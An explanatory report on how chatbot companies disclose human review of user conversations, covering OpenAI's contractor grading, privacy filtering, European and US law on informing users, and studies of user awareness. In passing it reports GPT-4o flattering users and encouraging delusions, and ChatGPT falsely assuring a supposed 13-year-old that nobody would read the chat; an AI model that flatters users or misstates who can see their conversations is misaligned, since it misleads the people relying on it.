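Anthropic is more open when a government requests user data. In its report on such requests, it writes that "users have a right to know when their data is requested". It notifies them unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency, such as an imminent risk of serious harm. The same rule, including the exception for emergencies, would work for safety review.

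In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations whose data it had previously not kept. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* tells business customers that a flag can lead to "human review", that only a small set of approved reviewers can carry it out, and that a tamper-proof log records every time they open a conversation. Eligible organisations can also get audit logs.

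CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic later dropped the retention requirement for some customers after they objected. Anthropic also told those customers they could decide who reviews flagged activity. Consumers have no comparable choice and can't negotiate as a bank can, but judging by the logs, the obstacle to telling them about human review doesn't seem to be mainly technical.

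For safety review, the three companies' published rules compare as follows.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads | A small trained team, employer unclear | Reviewers, including some from service providers | Designated Trust & Safety staff |
| What leads to a reading | Signs of planned violence, or of acute distress in a linked teenager or a user with a trusted contact | Rule violations and chats "flagged as problematic" | Possible violations of the Usage Policy, or signs that the user is under 18 |
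| Can the reader see who the user is? | Unclear | Service providers get chats without the account; unclear for Google's own staff | Unclear, but an older policy allowed re-identification |
| How long the company keeps the chat | Normally up to 30 days after deletion, longer for security or legal reasons | Up to three years once reviewed | Up to two years once flagged, and up to seven for the scores |
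| Opt-out from safety review | None | None | None |
| Opt-out from use for improvement | Training setting | Keep activity setting or a temporary chat | Training setting or an incognito chat, but not for flagged chats |
| Where users can read about human reviewers | Transparency page and help article; also the terms in Europe | Privacy notice and Privacy Hub | Help articles |

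## Contractors who grade ChatGPT conversations: Project Lily in 2026

OpenAI describes its safety reviewers as a small team. It also pays hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations and grade them for quality, as Cox revealed on 14 September 2026. OpenAI calls this work Project Lily internally. The contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to real users, and sometimes they see the whole conversation. The leaked documents show them training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human.

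Those aims give grading a safety purpose of its own. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits blame suicides partly on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that agreed with users too readily. A contractor who marks down a reply for encouraging a delusion may keep a later user from going through what Allan Brooks did. But flattery does the most harm in personal conversations, so a company trying to correct it has a reason to grade those rather than requests to fix a spreadsheet. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI chooses which conversations to grade.

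### What a contractor sees

Contractors don't see usernames, but above the prompt they can see a summary of the user's *memories*, the notes ChatGPT keeps from earlier chats (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live.

A grader probably needs some of this. If ChatGPT leaves the meat out of a recipe because it remembers that the user is vegetarian, the reply looks like a mistake to a grader who doesn't know that. But a contractor who opens a chat about a cover letter may also learn from the summary what the user wrote months earlier about something else.

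*What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella's analysis of real ChatGPT memories, found that about 65 percent contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. Garimella also checked for subjects such as addiction, immigration status and domestic violence. If a summary drew on five memories and the other 35 percent were spread evenly among users, the chance that it drew on at least one of these more sensitive memories would be 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88 percent. The real chance is probably lower, because some people tell ChatGPT only about their code.

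### What the privacy filter removes

OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information before prompts reach the contractors, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. It filters the prompts with a program called Privacy Filter, according to Constantin. OpenAI has released a version for other developers and internally uses one with extra training.

Privacy Filter is a small language model that goes through a text once, labels the personal details, and replaces each with the name of its category. The eight categories are names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It is meant to leave public information alone, so it should replace a neighbour's name but not a president's.

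Suppose a user writes, "I'm Karen Holt, the only vet on the island. Since my husband's trial ended on 3 May I've been drinking before surgery." A filter that worked perfectly would mask her name and the date, but any neighbour could still recognise her from the rest, which includes the admission that could end her career. None of the filter's eight categories covers health, crime or family trouble, and masking those too would leave the contractor almost nothing to grade.

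OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool". On a standard test, the released version found about 98 percent of the personal details. At that rate, if the errors were independent, a conversation with 20 such details would have about a one in three chance of reaching the contractor with at least one unmasked. OpenAI's own version may do better on real chats.

The filter is more likely to miss rare or regionally uncommon names, according to The Decoder. People with such names are also the easiest to find online, so they most need the protection. Developers can make the filter mask more aggressively, but it then removes more harmless words. If it masks dates, a contractor can't tell whether ChatGPT got them right.

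OpenAI recommends human review as well as the filter for legal, medical and financial text. That is sensible for accuracy, but anyone reviewing a medical chat has to read whatever the filter missed.

### Where OpenAI had told users

Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. Constantin reported that OpenAI didn't answer before the article appeared but later pointed to a help page. That page was probably the one that lists four reasons people may access content, including to improve the models.

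OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* already included that wording in June 2026, three months before the investigation, so OpenAI could have answered the question with a link. A disclosure does little for users if the company doesn't produce it when a reporter asks. Still, the delay doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted to hide anything, since press offices miss deadlines.

A user curious about how OpenAI improves its models would more naturally open *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The June version doesn't mention human readers, and neither does the mid-August version, even under the heading "What the process looks like". There, OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training data. OpenAI's US privacy policy, updated four days before Cox's article, gives "to develop new features" as its example of improving the services.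 Someone who had read all of this would still picture software learning from text, without contractors.

OpenAI was once more direct. Beebom wrote, in an undated article about settings that OpenAI has since changed, that ChatGPT showed new users a warning not to share sensitive information because their chats could be reviewed. The warning appeared in the product itself, but only on first use. Beebom preferred Google's approach of telling Gemini users on the homepage. A reminder there can reach someone who signed up for homework help and two years later starts writing about a divorce.

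Cox asked a person who works with the prompts whether ChatGPT's users know that people are reading. The person said no, and that users wouldn't imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. This is only one worker's view of 900 million users, but the worker has seen what people type, and users would presumably leave some of it out if they expected someone to read it.

### A lawsuit, but little from regulators

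Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action that same week, probably on 16 September. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

"Millions" is plausible. If 300 contractors each read 100 conversations a day for 250 days a year (all three numbers are invented), they would read 7.5 million a year. Even if each conversation came from a different person, fewer than one in 100 of ChatGPT's weekly users would have a chat graded, so the risk to an individual user is probably small.

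If a regulator or lawmaker had taken up Project Lily by early December, the move had attracted little attention. Eight US state attorneys general announced lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October, but many of their accusations echo claims recently settled with Meta, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The Meta settlement concerned teenagers and social media. Citing a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court, Constantin argued that OpenAI was required to tell Europeans about the contractors when it collected their chats. Journalists were still covering the subject in November, as in WKNO's *OpenAI's effort to use human reviewers to evaluate ChatGPT raises privacy questions* (2026).

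In 2019, too, customers learned that people were grading their Siri and Alexa recordings only because workers talked to reporters. Apple and Google then suspended grading and later limited it to users who had agreed, while OpenAI has left grading of ChatGPT conversations on by default.

### Grading at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. It does so only for users who allow it, according to Constantin. Claude's users had to choose whether to allow this, at sign-up or in the 2025 pop-up, whereas ChatGPT users have to find the setting. But Claude's users could agree without realising that a person might read their conversations.

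Contractors have also graded conversations with Meta AI. In August 2025, four who had done so through the outsourcing firms Outlier and Alignerr told Business Insider that they had seen users' full names, phone numbers, email addresses and selfies, and that some users had sent explicit photographs. One estimated that more than half of the chats contained personal details. Meta replied that it limits the personal information contractors see and instructs them on how to handle it.

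Hiding the account name does little to conceal the identity of a user who has sent a selfie. The estimate of more than half is one worker's impression of an unknown sample, so it can't be applied to ChatGPT, but it does suggest that people doing this work routinely see personal details.

### When someone in distress is in the sample

A grader can be given a conversation with a person in danger even if it was never flagged. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT about life insurance late at night and adds, "They'd manage fine without me." A classifier scores the message 0.40 for self-harm, below the threshold, so no safety reviewer sees it. Weeks later, a contractor is given the conversation and rates whether ChatGPT's reply was too flattering.

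The contractor may be the first person to learn how the man felt, but doesn't have his name and can't contact him. OpenAI hired the contractor only to judge the reply. In its articles on improving its models, OpenAI doesn't mention any way for a contractor to pass a conversation to the safety team. Even if there is one, the safety team could get the warning weeks too late.

Such cases are probably not rare. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If contractors read only one randomly chosen message from each of the 7.5 million conversations in the earlier example, they would see about 3,750 of these messages a year, or 15 every working day. The number would be higher if they read whole conversations, and lower if OpenAI first removed flagged chats from the sample.

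OpenAI could give graders a button that sends a worrying conversation to the safety reviewers. This would catch some people the classifier missed, and their conversations would be useful for training it. But the safety team would need to know whose chat it was, so OpenAI would have to keep a link between graded chats and accounts, which would weaken the protection that hiding usernames gives everyone else. A contractor's hunch about a stranger could also lead to a police visit. The button would probably still be worth having if it only sent conversations to trained reviewers, who would decide what to do.

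### What the opt-out covers

ChatGPT's users can decline grading but not safety review. The table applies OpenAI's published rules to personal accounts.

| What the user does | Can a contractor grade the chat? | Can a safety reviewer read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the settings alone | Yes | Yes, if flagged |
| Turns off "Improve the model for everyone" | Not new chats, but possibly earlier ones | Yes, if flagged |
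| Turns it off, then clicks thumbs up or thumbs down | Possibly, including the entire chat | Yes, if flagged |
| Uses a temporary chat | No | Probably, if flagged |

The second row matters most to anyone who opted out after reading about Project Lily. Opting out applies only to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, so it doesn't withdraw earlier ones. OpenAI doesn't use chats from companies that buy ChatGPT Business or Enterprise for training unless those companies agree.

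Anthropic may use flagged chats to train models for its safety team even if the user has opted out, according to the company's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026). This exception makes sense because a classifier needs real examples of what it is supposed to find.

Turning off the improvement setting does not reduce safety for someone who confides in ChatGPT while in distress. New chats no longer go to contractors, who can't help, but reviewers who might help can still see them.

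## Whether a privacy policy counts as informing users

When Cox asked where OpenAI tells users about its contractors, the company eventually pointed to a help page. Whether that is a good answer depends on what "telling" has to achieve. A company can meet a legal duty to give notice by publishing a document that hardly anyone opens. A user can consent, in a sense that many courts accept, by ticking a box under terms they have never read. A user can also learn from a newspaper, rather than from the company, that people read chats. So it makes sense to ask separately whether the company gave notice, whether the user consented, and whether the user knows.

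### The European duty to inform

Article 13 of the GDPR requires a company that collects data from someone to tell them at the time what it will use the data for, on what legal ground, who will receive the data and how long it will keep the data. Article 12 requires this information to be concise, easy to find and in plain language. Article 14 extends the duty to people whose data came from somebody else, such as a friend whose messages a user pastes into a chat. The friend will rarely be told, because companies can rely on an exception for cases where informing people would take disproportionate effort.

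Neither list includes whether a person or a program will look at the data. The closest item requires a company to disclose when software alone makes a significant decision about someone. A provider may therefore have to explain that its software bans users automatically, but no similar item covers staff reading the chats before a ban.

Whether a company must mention human review therefore depends on the general requirement to be open. The fullest official guide to that requirement is *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017), by the Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board. The guidelines aren't binding and weren't written with chatbots in mind. Their central idea is that people should be able to foresee what a company will do with their data, and not be surprised by it later.

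The Working Party accepts an online privacy statement as a normal way to inform people, but chatbot companies have more trouble following its advice on wording. In its guidelines, it gives "We may use your personal data to develop new services" as an example of a sentence that is too vague. OpenAI's American policy, which the GDPR doesn't govern, uses nearly the same phrase, "to develop new features". "Monitoring any Content", which is also in the European policy, is similarly vague. For unexpected uses of data, the Working Party calls for a separate, unambiguous account of the most important consequences. In safety review, the most important consequences are that a stranger may read the chat, close the account or call the police.

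The guidelines also discourage words such as "may", "some" and "often", but a company can use them if it can show why it couldn't avoid them. Human review seems a fair case for this exception, since a company can't know in advance whose chats its staff will read. It could still state what leads staff to read a chat.

Where the information appears also matters. Many privacy statements have layers, with a short overview that links to the details. The Working Party wants the overview to include the uses of data that affect people most and those that could surprise them. Given the anger in August 2025, human review of chats probably belongs there. Companies must also keep this information separate from contract terms and actively direct people to it. By that standard, OpenAI's plainest sentence to European users about human review is in the wrong document, because it appears in the Terms of Use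 and not in the privacy policy.

Teenagers have their own right to this information in language they can understand, even if a parent has consented. OpenAI's help article of summer 2026 is hard to reconcile with that right, because it mentioned the reviewers only in a section addressed to parents.

In one example in the guidelines, a bank learns of a suspicious transfer from another bank and reports it under money-laundering law. It mustn't warn the account holder, but it should tell all customers when they open an account that it may use their data to look for money laundering. A chatbot company could do the same at sign-up. The company also has a weaker case for secrecy than the bank, which falls under Article 14 because its tip came from another bank. Chatbot users provide their data themselves, so Article 13 applies, and it has no exception for secrecy, though national laws can add one.

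Even a plain notice does not by itself allow a company to use sensitive data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from using data about health and other sensitive subjects unless a specific exception applies. "Legitimate interests", the ground on which OpenAI bases much of its monitoring, is not one of the exceptions. The exceptions do include explicit consent and protecting someone's life, but the second applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, which would rarely be true of someone who is typing. National laws can add exceptions based on substantial public interest.

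A message about wanting to die is very likely health data, at least once a company has scored it for suicide risk. A notice in a privacy policy can't supply explicit consent to human review of that message, because the user does nothing to express agreement. The tick box in Trusted Contact comes closer to explicit consent, provided the user learns about the reviewers before ticking it. How Article 9 applies to safety review of chats is unsettled, but the same doubt about health data helped keep Facebook's suicide reviewers out of the EU.

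### Shareholders' comments, a bank's log and an annulled fine

The EU's highest court has ruled on whether a company can avoid the duty to inform people by withholding their names from an outside firm. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments, without names, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several commenters complained that the agency hadn't told them about Deloitte. A lower court held that the data protection regulator should have examined whether the comments were personal data from Deloitte's point of view.

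On 4 September 2025 the higher court rejected that approach in *EDPS v SRB*. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), the duty to inform is part of the relationship between a person and the organisation that collects the data. A court therefore has to judge it as of the time of collection and from the collector's point of view.

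Constantin applied this ruling to Project Lily. The comparison is a good one because OpenAI knows whose chats it is collecting, so it would have had to inform the user even if a contractor could never identify who wrote the prompt. The court also held that people's opinions are by nature closely linked to them, which would cover much of what they confide to a chatbot.

The ruling doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law. It concerns a separate regulation for EU institutions, although A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data* describes that regulation as very closely modelled on the GDPR. The court also sent the case back to the lower court without finally deciding whether the agency had failed in its duty. It addressed when the duty applies, not how plainly a company has to write, so a company could follow the judgment and still call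 its contractors "service providers".

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2023 that employees who follow their employer's instructions are not "recipients" of the data. The case concerned a man who was both a customer and an employee of the Finnish bank Pankki S and wanted to know who had looked at his data in late 2013, when and why. Under this ruling, the list of recipients that Article 13 requires must include an outsourcing firm whose workers read chats, but can leave out the provider's own safety team. This distinction makes little sense for users, since both groups are strangers to them.

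In the Finnish customer's case, the court held that people can ask a company when and why its staff consulted their data, though usually not for the employees' names. OpenAI says it logs all human access to users' content, so a user in Paris could ask whether anyone has read her chats, and when. She would find out only after the fact, and only if she asked. National law might allow OpenAI to withhold the answer during a police investigation, and Google might be unable to answer for chats it has disconnected from an account.

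The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, came closest to testing OpenAI's own policy. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million. The violations included training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and failing to meet "information obligations towards users", according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

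The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole order on 18 March 2026, holding that the Garante should have handed the case to the Irish authority. The Irish authority had become responsible for OpenAI on 15 February 2024, after the Garante opened its proceedings but nine months before it imposed the fine. OpenAI had appealed on ten grounds, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, and the court considered only the first, which was about which country's authority could decide the case.

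The court therefore never decided whether ChatGPT's privacy policy had informed its users. Its judgment refers only to alleged shortcomings in the policy and doesn't mention people reading chats, so even a ruling on the merits might not have settled whether users were told about human review. The Garante had already sent the parts of the case it considered ongoing to the Irish regulator, which would now most likely have to make any European decision on OpenAI's wording.

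### Deception in the United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Articles 12 to 14, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deception. Its long-standing policy defines deception as a statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. A company may therefore face FTC action even if the truth appears somewhere in its documents.

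In 2007 and 2008, the retailer Sears paid some visitors to its websites $10 to install software that it said would track their "online browsing". The software recorded nearly everything they did online, including in secure sessions with other companies, and some of what they did offline. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2009), Sears disclosed this only in a long licence agreement. Research Live's *FTC raps Sears over website tracking software* reported that the notice was in the 75th line. Under the settlement, Sears had to describe any future tracking on a screen separate from the licence agreement and get express consent before installing the software.

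The television maker Vizio recorded what was on the screens of 11 million of its televisions, second by second, and sold the data. The FTC alleged that Vizio presented the feature as "Smart Interactivity", which "enables program offers and suggestions", without mentioning the recording. Vizio paid $2.2 million in 2017 and agreed to disclose its data collection prominently and get express consent.

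When Vizio added tracking to older televisions, it showed owners an on-screen message that then timed out, according to InfoLawGroup's *FTC and NJ AG Reach $2.2 Million Settlement* (2017). Vizio's message told owners that the privacy policy had changed and that Smart Interactivity was on but could be turned off in the settings. It did not mention that the television was recording what they watched. A chatbot pop-up that mentioned only "monitoring" would similarly fail to tell users that people might read their conversations.

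These cases support critics of chatbot companies less than they may seem to. Both ended in settlements, which bind only the companies that signed them. The Vizio case was also about more than fine print, since the complaint alleged that the company's privacy policies initially didn't mention the tracking (WilmerHale, *VIZIO To Pay 2.2 Million To Settle Consumer Tracking Charges*, 2017). And Vizio's customers didn't know the company was collecting anything, whereas chatbot users knowingly send the company every message.

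A chatbot company takes a greater risk when it reassures people. Anthropic tells users who have seen its crisis banner, "Your Claude activity stays private", and ChatGPT told a supposed 13-year-old that nobody would read the chat. If a reasonable person would take such statements to mean that staff can't read the conversation, a contrary line in a policy would be much like the 75th line of Sears's text. It is an open question whether the FTC would treat a chatbot's false answer as a statement by the company.

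### What a reasonable user would have understood

In *Calhoun v. Google*, users of Google's Chrome browser sued because Google received data about their browsing even though they had left "sync" off. Sync copies users' browsing data to their Google account, and Google's notice for Chrome promised that the personal information Chrome stores wouldn't go to Google unless users turned sync on. Google argued that the plaintiffs had consented because they had all accepted its general privacy policy, which disclosed this kind of collection.

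The trial judge held a seven-and-a-half-hour hearing, with experts, on whether Google collected the same data from people using other browsers. The judge found that it mostly did, applied Google's general privacy policy, and ruled for Google. The federal appeals court for the western states reversed that decision in August 2024. In *Calhoun v. Google, LLC*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) wrote that the trial judge should have asked how an ordinary user, who doesn't have "the skill of an experienced business lawyer", would have understood Google's statements.

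Under the decision, the company has to prove that users actually consented to the particular practice or to something substantially the same. Its statements aren't enough if a user could plausibly read them as not disclosing the practice. "Monitoring any Content" would probably fail this test for human review, because a user could easily take it to mean monitoring by software.

But a broad policy can sometimes be enough for consent. Judge Smith distinguished two earlier cases in which the same court had accepted general privacy policies as consent, because the plaintiffs there hadn't pointed to a more specific statement that suggested the opposite. The decision relied instead on a case in which Facebook had assured people in its help centre that it wouldn't receive certain data after they logged out. Chatbot companies' help pages are therefore important too. One OpenAI help article mentions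 the company's trained team only in connection with reviewing what other people report. A lawyer could argue that this article undoes whatever consent OpenAI gets from its policy.

The ruling has helped Chrome users less than its wording suggests. In June 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to let them sue as a class. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Class Certification* (2025) lists places where users could have learned of the practice, such as help pages and other websites' policies. People had opened Google's privacy policy more than 225 million times in a little over two years. Tens of millions of account holders had seen a banner on the subject, and about 89 percent of them had agreed to it. Since each user might have seen and understood something different, the judge saw no way to decide whether they had consented for all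 of them at once. Bloomberg Law's *Chrome Users Won’t See Quick Review of Class Status Denial* (2025) reports that the users were also refused a quick appeal.

A company that scatters its disclosures over many pages therefore makes it harder for users to sue as a group over not having understood them. Few people will sue a technology company alone because one reviewer read their conversations against their wishes. The Google Assistant users whose recordings went to reviewers also failed to get permission to sue as a group.

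### Laws that make chatbots say they aren't human

Several American states have passed laws on what chatbots must disclose, mostly to keep users from mistaking the program for a person. Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, applies to chatbots that offer something like therapy. The provider must disclose that the chatbot is an AI before the first use, again after a week's absence, and whenever the user asks. The law also limits the sale and sharing of what users type.

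New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Providers must tell users that they aren't communicating with a human at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues. Providers must also have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to a crisis service.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar notice if a reasonable person could otherwise be misled. Users the provider knows are minors get a reminder every three hours. Providers must publish their procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

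As enacted, none of these laws requires a provider to tell users that people may read their chats. California's comes closest because it requires providers to publish their procedure, and a provider that uses human review would almost certainly have to mention it to describe that procedure honestly. But the description can go on a web page that users have to find, and the annual report covers referrals rather than human review of chats.

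The reminders could make the misunderstanding worse. A New Yorker who is told every three hours that they are not talking to a human may reasonably conclude that no human is involved at all, even while the conversation is waiting for a human reviewer. The notice is accurate about the replies but omits that people may read the conversation. Lawmakers could correct this by requiring providers to add one sentence about human review to the reminder they already have to show.

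### Arguments for relying on the policy

One argument for policy notices is that they are public. Few users read them, but journalists, lawyers and services such as ConductAtlas do, and they warn the public when something is wrong. Regulators can also hold a company to what it has published. A policy could therefore protect people who never open it, much as food labels protect shoppers who don't read them.

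This is a good argument for having policies, but it holds only if experts can learn something from them. Experts could not have learned about the contractors from OpenAI's American policy and terms, and Cox learned about them from leaked documents.

Providers can also point out that users accepted the terms. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), a free-market legal group, made this argument in a brief supporting Google. It warned of "disastrous, unintended consequences" if people could sue over practices to which they had knowingly consented, according to WLF's *Calhoun v. Google* (2024). The argument has some merit, because ordinary commerce depends on agreements that few people read in full. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue that consent can't cover every detail even in medicine. For example, a patient can agree to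 an operation without hearing about each stitch.

Users who accept a privacy policy may not have knowingly agreed to everything it covers. Onora O'Neill argued in *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003) that agreeing to something doesn't mean agreeing to everything it involves, because the person may not see the connection. Someone can accept "monitoring" and still sincerely object to a contractor reading about their marriage, even if the monitoring includes that. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish two senses of consent in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). Consent can mean that someone understood a practice and authorised it, or only that an institution followed its rules for getting a signature, and accepting unread terms is consent only in the second sense.

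The provider's best answer is that a user, like the patient, doesn't need every detail. But a patient who doesn't need to hear about stitches would still want to know that students will watch the examination. One of the first things people want to know about an intimate matter is who is looking at it, and "monitoring" leaves that out.

For safety review, though, the argument about consent is partly beside the point, because users can't decline the review without giving up the product. It would be more honest for companies to defend safety review as a condition of the service, justified by the danger it prevents, and to tell users about it so they can decide what to write. Companies can let users refuse grading, however, and that choice means little unless users know what grading involves.

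Another defence, that people skip long warnings anyway, also counts against the policy. Experiments would have to show how many people do so, but if nobody reads long texts, the policy doesn't inform anyone either. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argued in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) that a notice short enough to read leaves out the details that matter, while a complete one is too long to read. Human review largely avoids this problem, because a dozen words are enough to tell users the most important fact, that a person may read flagged conversations.

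### What people expect of a chatbot

The most persuasive argument for the providers is that disclosing human review only in the privacy policy doesn't surprise users, because people already expect companies to watch for abuse. Banks look for fraud, and schools look for threats. Few people who have thought about it would be shocked to learn that someone checks a message about killing a former girlfriend.

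In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the setting, not on whether it stays secret. A patient's test results can properly go to a specialist but not to an employer. Judging a case requires looking at who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and on what conditions it is shared. Consent is only one possible condition, so a practice may be acceptable without it.

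Providers can use this to defend human review. Passing a credible threat to a trained reviewer, who looks at it only to prevent violence, fits what people expect of most institutions. Providers can also defend a new practice that people don't expect, if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one.

A chatbot answers at any hour, seems patient and asks follow-up questions, so people use it like a diary, a friend or a therapist rather than like a bank. People don't expect a stranger to read their diary. Therapy is the comparison that best justifies a provider's review of conversations, but therapists normally warn patients that they may pass on threats, so it also supports telling users plainly that someone may read what they write.

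If a company wants users to expect that staff will sometimes read what they write to its chatbot, it has to tell them so where they will see it. Providers could fairly argue that a chatbot isn't a therapist, as OpenAI's lawyers have in court, and that people are still working out what to expect from such a new product. But people can't adjust their expectations to a practice they haven't heard of.

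People may also expect software to scan their messages without expecting a person to read them. They may not object to a program checking every message for threats, because it can't gossip or recognise a neighbour. A novelist writing about a murder may approve of monitoring for abuse without imagining that a person could read her draft.

The best objection to plain notices is that "People may read your chats" could make a user believe that somebody reads most of them, when the chance for any one chat is small. Someone in despair might then write nothing. A provider could reduce the misunderstanding by stating what leads to a chat being read. Keeping people in despair from going silent is harder, and could be a reason to word the notice carefully or to show it at sign-up instead of during a crisis. That risk doesn't justify leaving people with a false belief that they rely on when deciding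 what to confide.

### Three sentences compared

How well a sentence informs users depends on the standard. The table applies four standards to shortened versions of providers' wording. "We monitor content to prevent misuse" resembles OpenAI's privacy policies, and "Authorised staff may access content to investigate abuse" resembles its help article. "Reviewers read some chats even with this setting off" is a blunter version of Google's exception for protection. No court has ruled on these sentences, so the legal entries are judgements about how the rules would probably apply.

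| | "We monitor content to prevent misuse" | "Authorised staff may access content to investigate abuse" | "Reviewers read some chats even with this setting off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR duty to inform | Doubtful: a purpose, but no sign of a surprising practice | Probably met for threats, doubtful for suicide | Incomplete: no purpose |
| US rule against deception | Not false, but wouldn't correct a promise of privacy | Could correct one only if users see it | Would correct one if it appears beside the setting |
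| Consent under *Calhoun* | Probably not | Arguable for threats, weak for suicide | Probably, for people who saw it and kept typing |
| Would someone who read it know that people read chats? | No | Yes, in cases of abuse | Yes |

None of the three would count as explicit consent under Article 9 to the use of health data, because a user can read any of them without agreeing to anything.

The sentence about authorised staff is an improvement because it mentions people. But the word "abuse" is a weakness, because users in distress would reasonably think it doesn't apply to them. "Authorised" also suggests a rare, formal procedure, which may not match how often staff open conversations.

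The sentence about the setting is the clearest to users but not the most legally complete. It corrects the most natural mistake, which is to think that turning off training stops people from reading the chats. But it doesn't explain why anyone reads them, which Article 13 requires, or what the reviewer can do. A company would still need a privacy policy to state the purposes, legal grounds and storage periods.

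The two kinds of notice therefore work best together. Beside the text box or the training setting, a provider could write, "If our software flags a chat because someone may be in danger, our staff may read it, even with this setting off." Both uses of "may" are accurate. A link could lead to the policy, which would name any outside firms and list the possible consequences. To find out whether somebody had read a particular chat, a user would still have to ask, as the Finnish bank's customer did. Users outside Europe might have no right to an answer.

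## What users understand, and whether a warning changes what they say

Courts ask what a reasonable user would have understood from a company's wording. Researchers have measured what actual users read and believe, but mostly about privacy in general. Few have tested how people respond when they learn, before they say anything, that another person may be listening or reading.

### Few people read the terms

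In *The biggest lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. A "quick join" button let them accept the privacy policy without reading it, and 74 percent used it. Everyone then saw the terms of service and spent an average of 51 seconds on them, long enough to read about 210 words at 250 words a minute.

The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with the NSA and with employers. Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network* quotes another clause, which required users to hand over their first-born child. According to Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 98 percent of participants missed these clauses. About 7 percent declined the terms, so most of them probably had some other reason.

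The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, but older people did little better. In a 2022 follow-up with 500 adults aged 50 and over, 83 percent accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or something similar, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service*.

These results apply fairly directly to a chatbot's terms and privacy policy, which people also see at sign-up, when they want to get on with something else. The results don't show that people would ignore a one-line warning beside the text box.

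Reading privacy policies more carefully wouldn't always tell users what happens to their chats. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) analysed the policies of six American chatbot developers, using criteria drawn mainly from California's privacy law. All six developers appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and their policies often lacked essential information about their practices.

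### What chatbot users believe

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 American adults in August and September 2024 for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*. All of them used general chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material to avoid attracting people who were especially worried about it.

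Seven of the 21 mistakenly believed that the health privacy law HIPAA, or something like it, protected their chats. One woman remembered signing confidentiality papers with therapists and assumed she had accepted something similar when she agreed to ChatGPT's terms. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used their chats, and 13 never read privacy policies.

Some interviewees talked freely because they thought of the chatbot as a machine. A young woman felt safer telling ChatGPT about traumatic experiences because it "isn't an actual person" and wouldn't judge her. Others suspected people might be involved, including a woman who believed researchers had access to her chats. The study included only 21 interviews, so it can show that these beliefs exist but not how common they are.

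Larger surveys have mostly asked about training. Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 3,270 British adults and found that many did not know how companies use their data or how to opt out. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes a study by Malki and colleagues in which many participants misunderstood what opting out of training or deleting data would do.

DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026 provides the most direct figure on human review. DuckDuckGo asked whether they knew six facts about AI chats, including that human employees can review them. Forty-three percent knew none of the six, as did about a third of active AI users.

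At most 57 percent of those surveyed knew about human review. The real share is probably much lower, because the 57 percent would also include people who knew only that employers can see work accounts. By comparison, 25 percent knew that courts or the police can demand chats. The survey may also overstate what people knew beforehand, because it is easy to say "I knew that" to a fact on a list.

PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026) points out that DuckDuckGo sells a rival, anonymous chat service and wrote the questions itself, which is a reason to be careful with the exact percentages. But a large gap in users' knowledge fits the interview findings and what smart-speaker owners knew in 2019.

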